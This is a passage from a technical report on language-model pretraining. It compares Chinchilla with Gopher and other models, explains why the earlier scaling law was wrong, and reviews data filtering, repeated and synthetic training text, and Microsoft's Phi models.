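Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 sections of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. Its bits per byte, the average information needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, was 3% lower on mathematics problems and 16% lower on old books from Project Gutenberg. These results need some caution because Chinchilla processed far more text and was more likely to have seen the test passages. Judging by the sampling shares, its training covered about three quarters of DeepMind's book collection, compared with about a seventh for Gopher, so the large gain on books may be partly memorization. Hoffmann and colleagues raise the general concern about overlap between training and test text, and put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests.

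Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but its unprompted output was about as toxic. An automatic classifier scored 25,000 unprompted samples from each model, and the average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

### Comparisons with other developers' models

Megatron-Turing NLG had 7.6 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about 46% more training compute, but it scored lower on four of the five tests on which the two can be compared.

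| Test | Chinchilla | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 78.2% |
| Winogrande | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| LAMBADA | 77.4% | 76.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| PIQA | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Most of these margins are small. The gap on RACE-h was 34 points, but the two developers presented the questions differently, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn against comparing those scores. The two companies also used different training text. Still, Megatron-Turing NLG was trained with 46% more compute and should have been expected to perform better, but it matched or slightly trailed a model that needed far less compute to run.

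Jurassic-1 shows how much the choice of training text can matter. It was trained with about half of Chinchilla's compute and fewer than two tokens per parameter, yet it was better than Chinchilla at predicting two sections of the Pile, mathematics problems and chat logs from Ubuntu users. On the chat logs, its bits per byte were 16% lower. Jurassic-1's advantage there most likely came from its training text, and it outweighed Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and training tokens.

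### Other differences between the two models

Gopher and Chinchilla came from the same developer and shared an architecture and a text collection, which makes them much better to compare than any two models from different companies. Their training compute differed by only 2% to 17%, depending on how it is counted. But DeepMind improved its training recipe between the two runs, so they differed in more than parameter count and number of training tokens.

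| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW |
| Stored parameters | 16-bit | 16-bit, with a 32-bit copy |
| Tokenizer | Simplifies special characters | Keeps special characters |
| Web pages from MassiveWeb | 48% of training text | 45% |
| Books | 27% | 30% |
| Computer code | 3% | 4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 1% |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Tokens per update | 3 million, later 6 million | 1.5 million, later 3 million |

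The optimiser is the rule for updating a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and AdamW gave the lower final loss both times. AdamW's loss fell below Adam's only after about 80% of the training run, so stopping the comparison earlier would have favoured Adam.

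Numerical precision matters because each update to a parameter is so small that rounding to 16 bits can erase it. For Gopher, DeepMind rounded up or down at random so that small changes would survive on average, but *Scaling Language Models* reports that this did not fully restore the performance of 32-bit parameters. Chinchilla's optimiser kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model with each system's optimiser and precision, and Chinchilla's combination clearly beat Gopher's.

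The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, changed less. About 94% of the tokens stayed the same, but the new version no longer replaced special characters with simpler ones (x² with x2, for example). According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this helped with mathematics and chemistry. They report no separate test of the sampling shares, which changed by only a few percentage points.

Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from a better training recipe rather than from how compute was split between parameters and training text. DeepMind never trained a 280-billion-parameter model with the new recipe or a 70-billion-parameter model with the old one, so it is unknown how much each change contributed to the 7.6-point gain on MMLU. It is more certain that the new split helped than how much it helped, because the model trained on more text still performed better in the trial at 10²¹ FLOP,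 where both models had the same batch size and peak learning rate.

### Why the earlier law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, because smaller steps late in training bring the loss down further. Kaplan and colleagues planned most runs to last about 130 billion tokens and used the losses partway through those runs as the results for shorter training. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there, which made short training on little text look worse than it was.

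Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning a training run for over 25% more tokens than it used clearly raised its final loss. But they did not show that this changes which model size is best, and two later studies suggest that it barely does.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then corrected its method one step at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the earlier corrections, except that the last uses a constant learning rate after warm-up.

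| Method | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimiser settings, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction is to include the layer that turns a model's final internal values into a probability for each possible token, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this layer holds 94% of the parameters used in arithmetic in the smallest model but only 8% in the largest. The largest model is 174 times the size of the smallest when the layer is counted, but appears to be about 2,500 times the size when it is not. Leaving the layer out therefore makes the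 best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it actually does.

The warm-up distorted the results for small models in another way. Every model's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which at the smallest budgets was about as long as the whole run should have been. Small models needed extra tokens to complete it, and this inflated the apparent optimal number of tokens at low compute. The number then grew slowly at higher budgets, so nearly all the extra compute seemed best used on larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model a warm-up with as many tokens as it had parameters.

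The last correction was to the optimiser settings. The older method used about half a million tokens for each update, so a small model with the best split of compute between model size and data made only a few hundred updates before its compute ran out. Smaller batches, with suitable learning rates, allowed many more. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this problem and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73 but left the other two errors in place. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but restored those two errors, they got 0.717.

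Learning-rate decay made little difference because the best runs were too short. None used more than 10 billion tokens, at which point a schedule planned for 131 billion had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. With everything else corrected, a constant learning rate gave an exponent of almost exactly 0.5. The scaling law that Porian and colleagues fitted to these runs also predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute budget, which was about 23,000 times their largest. Decay still lowers the loss, so developers have good reason to use it.

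*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, the second study, relies mostly on simulation. It takes the loss formula fitted to DeepMind's runs, leaves out the embedding parameters, and simulates 20 models in the older study's range of sizes. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Both are close to the older study's published 0.73, even though the formula implies about 0.5 when all parameters are counted. In a small experiment with five models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Switching from the older learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation implies that it should have fallen.

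*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the discrepancy to parameter counting at small scale, while Porian and colleagues found that counting explained less than half of the drop between their first and last exponents. The findings differ partly because the first study set out to explain the published exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88. Porian's stepwise experiment is the stronger evidence because it changed the training itself and gave similar results on a second dataset. Both studies trace the error to small models, where leaving a layer out of the count or using a long warm-up has a large effect, and most of Kaplan's models were far smaller than DeepMind's.

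Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws would eventually conflict. Their recommended split used so little text that, at some compute budget, the predicted loss would fall below the minimum their data law gave for that amount of text. They estimated that the conflict would arise at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. Megatron-Turing NLG used almost exactly that much compute.

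### Later estimates of the best ratio

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb, but later estimates vary.

Meta did its own scaling study before training the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it estimated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is training compute, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 15% with every tenfold increase in compute. But Meta's fixed-compute runs stopped at 10²² FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of 3,800, much further than DeepMind's did.

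The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, also found a higher best ratio of tokens to parameters than DeepMind had, and credited improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues doubt that explanation, since their own models had most of the same improvements and their results were still close to DeepMind's law. Their best ratios ranged from 14 to 16 on one dataset and from 11 to 22 on the other. They had tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the results toward that ratio, though their checks suggest that the effect was small.

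DeepSeek found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Part of its evidence is that its exponent for model size was higher on OpenWebText2, at 0.578, than on its main dataset. Porian and colleagues also trained on OpenWebText2 but got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for the compute involved. If so, the higher exponent is weaker evidence for DeepSeek's finding.

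The ratio also depends on what counts as a parameter. When Porian and colleagues added the compute for attention to their measure of model size, the predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget rose by about 16 billion parameters. With compute fixed, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so this lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about a third. The tokenizer matters too. Jurassic-1's had a larger vocabulary than Gopher's, so the same number of tokens probably covered more text.

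The rule also may not apply to other designs or to repeated text. One study that Porian and colleagues cite found an exponent of only 0.35 for a simpler type of neural network, so its need for data grows much faster than a transformer's. When fresh text is scarce, the best ratio can be far below 20, as in the previous section's experiment, where it was 0.7.

The choice between 20 and 41 tokens per parameter matters little to a developer. By the previous section's approximation, using 41 when 20 is best raises the reducible loss by less than 1%, and the resulting smaller model takes less compute to run. The ratios used in the early 2020s, between 0.5 and 1.7, were too low by any of these laboratories' estimates.

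## Experiments that keep compute fixed and change only the text

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than how it split its compute, but experiments on training text can isolate the effect of the text. Researchers fix the model's size, the number of tokens and the training recipe, train one model on each of several text collections, and compare the scores. Every model then uses the same compute, and any difference in scores larger than random variation comes from the text.

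### How a quality filter works

Most of the text in these experiments comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam and duplicate text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a testbed built from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Participants choose text from this pool, train a model with DCLM's fixed code and settings, and score it on 53 tasks. The runs come in five sizes, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens (2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens (1.1 × 10²² FLOP).

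To make their own collection, Li and colleagues extracted the readable text from each page, applied simple rules against spam, and removed near-duplicates. They then trained a small classifier to tell good text from ordinary text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. The roughly 200,000 examples of good text came from a public set of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. About 200,000 random web pages served as ordinary text. They used the classifier to score every page and kept the top 10%, which left 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original pool.

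The table compares versions of this filter. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, which took 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The first score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100.

| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction answers and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
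| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The choice of examples mattered more than the cutoff. A filter trained on Wikipedia as its example of good writing did no better than RefinedWeb, a collection cleaned only by rules and deduplication, which scored 36.9 in a separate comparison at the same scale. More elaborate filters didn't help either. In a test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, filtering by asking a language model whether each page was useful gave a score of 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the small classifier.

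*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered using a language model's scores instead of ready-made examples. Its developers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. To predict these scores with much less compute, they used an existing program to turn each page into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear formula to 410,000 of the scored pages to turn those numbers into a score. They kept pages with a rounded predicted score of 3 or more, which cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Scoring all the pages took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, more than the 3,700 hours DCLM lists for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. A model's training compute doesn't include that work, although any number of later models can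 reuse the filtered text.

The two filters give high ratings to mostly different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied both to one snapshot of Common Crawl. Of the documents that at least one filter rated highly, only 10% got a high rating from both.

### What filtering gained

The FineWeb developers trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each text collection, using 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per model. The model trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% and 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best public collection on this test, needed about 300 billion, which is a compute multiplier of about eight for FineWeb-Edu.

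DCLM's text did even better than FineWeb-Edu's. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on both collections. After 140 billion tokens, the DCLM model scored higher than the FineWeb-Edu model did after 280 billion, with 44.1 against 41.9 on the 22 tasks and 38.3% against 37.3% on MMLU. After 280 billion tokens each, the DCLM model scored 50.8% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3%.

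Li and colleagues also compared their models with Meta's. Llama 2 7B used about seven times as much training compute as the DCLM model trained on 280 billion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | 22 tasks | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 7 billion parameters | 280 billion | 50.8% | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8% | 49.2 | 34.1 |

The multiplier is therefore above seven on MMLU, about seven on the 22 tasks, and lower on the full set. A longer DCLM run, with 2.6 trillion tokens and some added code and mathematics, scored 63.7% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% with 6.6 times the compute. These comparisons are less controlled because Meta used its own training recipe as well as its own text.

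The gain probably doesn't come from the filter favouring pages that contain the test questions. When Li and colleagues removed the passages that matched MMLU questions and trained again, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

### Text against model design, 2019 to 2025

Better text was only part of the progress in pretraining over these years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much came from text and how much from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open model recipe that represented public knowledge at the time and a text collection from the same year. A recipe covers the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from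 pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection selected with a trained filter.

Patel and Han then trained models with different combinations of training recipe and text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Comparing GPT-2 with OLMo 2 directly would mix the effects of newer text and newer design. Using the 2019 recipe on 2025 text shows the effect of the text, and the reverse combination shows the effect of the design.

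At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute multiplier was 12.0 for better text and 3.7 for better model design. Patel and Han divide the first by the second and describe the gain from text as 3.24 times the gain from model design. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and by that measure text accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

Improvements to the recipe and to the text were also mostly independent. A formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any cases where a recipe worked unusually well with a particular text. A developer could therefore expect most of the benefit of a better filter without redesigning the model. If scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, the two reductions in compute multiply, and the 2025 recipe with 2025 text would need about 44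 times less compute than the 2019 recipe with 2019 text to reach the same score.

Patel and Han compared the models by task scores rather than loss, because loss favors models whose training text resembles the test text. For example, the model trained on plain FineWeb had lower loss on Reddit posts and general web pages, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower loss on Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

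Task scores have drawbacks too. Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce noise. Modern filters tend to select text that helps with this kind of test. Ultra-FineWeb's filter, for example, predicts which text will improve a model's performance. Some of the 12.0 multiplier may therefore reflect a closer match between the text and the tests, and the multiplier could be smaller for other uses.

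The larger uncertainty is scale. With 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for a model of about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. GPT-3 took over 30,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not hold for large models:

- Many advances in model design were meant to make large training runs possible, not to save compute in small ones. Examples are mixture-of-experts layers, faster attention code, and changes that stop training from becoming unstable. An experiment with small models gives them little credit.
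- A small model has little room for useless information, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A large one may be able to absorb poor text and still learn from the useful parts.
- A large training run can exhaust a strictly filtered collection and has to repeat it, perhaps dozens of times. Even the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText would cover a 5.8-billion-token run without repetition, so this cost hardly arises at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

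### Strict filters and repeated text

DCLM avoids repeating text by giving each run a pool with 57 times as many tokens as it needs, so even a filter that keeps only 2% leaves enough tokens for the whole run. With this setup, the filters that work best for small models tend to work best for larger ones too. Across ten ways of selecting text, scores from the smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from models trained with about 280 times the compute.

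The largest training runs don't have 57 times the text they need. Su and colleagues estimate that about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. The supply is limited even without a quality filter. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that removing duplicates from 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl left 3.7 trillion.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that, for models that match images with captions, a standard filter that kept about 10% of the examples raised average accuracy by 7.5% at a small training budget. The advantage shrank as training continued, and eventually training on the unfiltered examples gave higher accuracy. By the time the model had processed about 450 million examples, counting repeats, it had seen each filtered example some 32 times.

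But repetition doesn't always cancel the benefit of good data. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They chose some subsets to be informative and others to be poor, with equal numbers of images from each category. Small informative subsets beat large poor ones at every compute budget, even though equal compute meant more passes over the smaller set. Models trained on poor subsets eventually got worse with further training, so extra compute could not make up for bad data.

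*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on one pass over RefinedWeb with models trained on ten passes over DCLM's filtered text, which is about a tenth of the size. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens, using 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. With the usual weight decay, ten passes over the filtered text scored 48.9 on DCLM's 22 tasks, compared with 55.0 for a single pass over fresh filtered text. Ten passes beat the single pass over RefinedWeb only when the weight decay was doubled, which raised the score to 52.3. When text is much scarcer than compute, Fang and colleagues expect a few passes over the larger collection to work better than very many over the smaller one.

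Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied that extreme in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Patel and Han cite. They took a random 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool, applied five filters to it, and trained models of several sizes for as long as it helped. DCLM's full filter left only 2.1% of the text, about 14 million tokens. The unfiltered text was the worst choice with little compute, but it eventually gave the lowest loss for models with at least 330 million parameters. For a 15-million-parameter model, it showed no sign of overtaking the text from most of the filters, which supports Patel and Han's argument about room for poor text.

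Large models could learn even from deliberately scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better on most of these mixtures than on the original text alone. A shuffled sentence about Paris still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that the words are related. False statements would probably do more harm, because they are harder for a model to recognise and discount.

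These findings are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues because the training budgets are so different relative to the amount of text. With a 1-billion-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens, the unfiltered text overtook the text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules only after about ten passes, or 100 billion tokens. Training for that many tokens on the filtered text would take nearly 80 passes. Extending the trend to DCLM's whole pool, Mohri and colleagues predict that removing the filter would begin to help at about 10³⁰ FLOP, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This prediction extrapolates a long way from small experiments. It is also about removing the filter entirely, and a moderately loose filter could overtake a strict one with much less compute.

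*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, by 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on the top 1% of pages had a loss of 2.80 because it had repeated those pages so often. A model trained on the next 9% had a loss of 2.33. The sensible cutoff therefore depends on how many tokens the developer plans to use, and a filter that works best in a short trial may be too strict for the final run.

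Researchers are less sure whether good text tolerates more repetition than ordinary text. Fang and colleagues found no clear sign that it does, and Lovelace and colleagues saw overfitting begin after a similar number of passes on FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studied one repeated collection within a larger mixture, found that text with a lower loss could generally be repeated more times. However, text with a low loss is easy to predict but not necessarily useful.

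In that experiment, the best number of repeats also rose slightly with model size when tokens per parameter stayed fixed. But when the repeated text stays fixed at 100 million tokens, a count chosen with a small model may be wrong for a larger one, according to *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026). Small trials are therefore less reliable for choosing the number of repeats than for choosing a filter.

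### Text that models rewrite

A developer can have a language model rewrite good pages instead of repeating them. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) called their version WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web*. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to paraphrase passages from C4 in styles such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format. They mixed the paraphrases with the original text in equal parts, because a model trained only on tidy prose might handle typing errors badly.

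Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained for 300 billion tokens, averaged 49.4% on eight general tasks with the mixture and about 47.4% with C4 alone. TruthfulQA alone accounted for roughly 40% of that gain. Maini and colleagues estimate that the mixture made pretraining about three times faster, but it made the model slightly worse at predicting C4.

Su and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting training text by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, which takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. When they replaced four of eight passes over high-quality pages with rewritten versions, the average score on ten tasks rose from 55.8% to 56.7%. Rewriting low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered the MMLU score by about a point, possibly because the rewriting introduced errors. Their best collection, which combined new filters with generated questions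 and answers, scored 59.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for DCLM's text.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports larger gains. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result. The table gives average scores on 14 tasks. Except in the first row, each mixture is 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and 40% synthetic text.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
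|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| With WRAP-style questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia, textbook-style text | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| With Nemotron-CC's synthetic text | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

BeyondWeb's advantage over plain RedPajama stayed near seven points at all three model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb matched the final RedPajama score after 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times fewer than the RedPajama model used. Rewriting explains only part of the advantage, because DatologyAI started from a high-quality selection of DCLM's text, which was already much better than RedPajama.

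A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* separates the two effects. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a budget of 20 billion tokens scored 45.5% when it saw 10 billion tokens of good web text twice. Replacing the second pass with rewritten versions of the same pages raised the score to 49.2%. Having a model continue existing passages gave only 46.2%. How well the rewriting is designed matters, though the rewriting model may also have added knowledge from its own training.

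*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison, with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

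Textbook-style text, which a model writes from a topic instead of a source page, was riskier. Microsoft's Phi models had made this approach well known. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on ordinary web text, and so did a mixture with two thirds textbooks. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and its advantage seemed to fade in larger models.

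Cosmopedia is also textbook-style, but it raised scores at every size in the *BeyondWeb* table. The share of synthetic text there was a moderate 40%, and DatologyAI measured task scores, while Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied human text. A model can get better at exam questions while getting worse at predicting ordinary prose, as WRAP showed to a mild degree.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better training text. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and sometimes did worse. Using a smaller model to rewrite text saves compute, but rewriting can still take a lot of compute compared with a small training run. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP just to read 85 billion tokens of source text, the amount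 used in one of the WRAP experiments. That is half the compute used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model in that experiment, and writing the new text takes additional compute. The reported speed-ups don't count the compute used for rewriting, so a developer saves compute overall only by using the rewritten text for a much larger model or for many models.

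## The Phi models: small models trained on curated and synthetic text

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to make up for limited compute with better text. Since June 2023, Microsoft has trained these small models partly on text written by larger OpenAI models, and has reported scores close to those of models trained with tens or hundreds of times as much compute. These reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because Microsoft kept most of the training text private, ran most of the tests itself, and usually changed the model's size, text and training recipe at the same time.

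| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 39 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | HumanEval 50.6% |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 115 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | MMLU 37.6% |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 520 | 2.3 × 10²² | MMLU 56.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10²² | MMLU 68.8% |
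| Phi-3-small | April 2024 | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | 690 | 2.0 × 10²³ | MMLU 75.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 340 | 4.0 × 10²³ | MMLU 78.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 710 | 8.4 × 10²³ | MMLU 84.8% |

Better text did not remove the need for compute. Microsoft used about 700 times as much compute to train Phi-4 as it had for phi-1.5, and more than DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

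### Phi-1 and StarCoder

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three sources of training text for phi-1, a model that writes short Python functions. The first was public Python code. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected 6 billion tokens from a pool of 35 billion. The second was just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using prompts that varied the topic and intended reader to limit repetition. The third was about 880,000 exercises with solutions, some 180 million tokens, which GPT-3.5 also wrote and which were saved for a final round of fine-tuning.

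Pretraining went through the selected code and the textbooks about eight times, for just over 50 billion tokens. Fine-tuning added up to 3 billion more, bringing total training compute to about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *StarCoder* (2023) introduced an open coding model of the same name from Hugging Face, ServiceNow and others. It has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 220 times as much compute.

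HumanEval has 164 problems. For each one, the model writes a Python function from a short description, and a program checks whether it works. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of them. StarCoder solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a more helpful prompt. On MBPP, a similar test of basic Python, phi-1 solved 55.5% and StarCoder solved 52.7%.

Much of phi-1's HumanEval score came from fine-tuning on exercises in the same format as the test. Before fine-tuning, it scored 29%, which is below StarCoder but high for a model pretrained with so little compute. StarCoder also improves a lot with fine-tuning. WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder fine-tuned on generated instructions, scored 57.3%.

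Gunasekar and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 350 million parameters, which help separate the effects of the three sources. On unfiltered code, the HumanEval score levelled off at 12.2%, even after about 200 billion tokens of training. Filtered code gave 17.7% after about 76 billion tokens, and adding the textbooks raised the score to 20.1%. Fine-tuning on the exercises then raised it to 45%.

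### From coding to general knowledge

Phi-1.5 has the same architecture as phi-1 but covers common sense and general knowledge as well as code. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes how Li, Bubeck and colleagues picked 20,000 topics, generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text, and added it to phi-1's training data. Training Meta's Llama 2 7B took about 70 times as much compute as training phi-1.5. The two models scored roughly the same on common-sense tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing short programs, compared with 14.6% for Llama 2 7B. But Llama 2 7B led by 8 points on MMLU and 10 on HellaSwag.

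A version of phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web text and code scored under 3% on GSM8K, so phi-1.5's mathematical ability came mainly from the synthetic text. A version trained on both web and synthetic text scored 44.6%, though it also trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5.

Microsoft trained phi-2 on the same sources plus more synthetic text and filtered websites, according to the model card, Microsoft's *phi 2*. The announcement, Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, says that the developers also transferred knowledge from phi-1.5 into the larger model. Counting phi-1.5's training would add only about 5% to phi-2's compute. The announcement claims better results than Llama 2 70B in both coding and mathematics, but its table supports only the coding claim. Phi-2 scored 53.7 against 38.3 in coding, and 61.1 against 64.1 in mathematics. The mathematics result is still impressive, because phi-2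 used about a thirty-seventh of the compute.

Phi-3's training began with filtered web text and finished with a mostly synthetic mixture. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) calls the aim a "data optimal regime", meaning text suited to a small model's limited capacity. The developers gave football results as an example of something worth teaching a large model but not a small one. Phi-3-mini was also heavily overtrained. Educating Silicon puts its 870 tokens per parameter at about 45 times the compute-optimal ratio, so its scores for its size reflect the quantity of its training text as well as the quality.

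### How Microsoft made Phi-4's text

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Most began with human writing. The developers searched web pages, books and code for educational material, split it into passages, and scored each passage for facts and reasoning. A language model then turned the high-scoring passages into exercises, discussions or worked arguments. For some datasets, a model criticised its own draft against a list of requirements and rewrote it, sometimes several times. For code, a model wrote instructions that could have produced an existing program. The developers kept the program and instructions only if code regenerated from those instructions closely matched the original.

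The Phi researchers also collected questions from websites and generated several answers to each. They dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. For the rest, they took the most common answer as correct.

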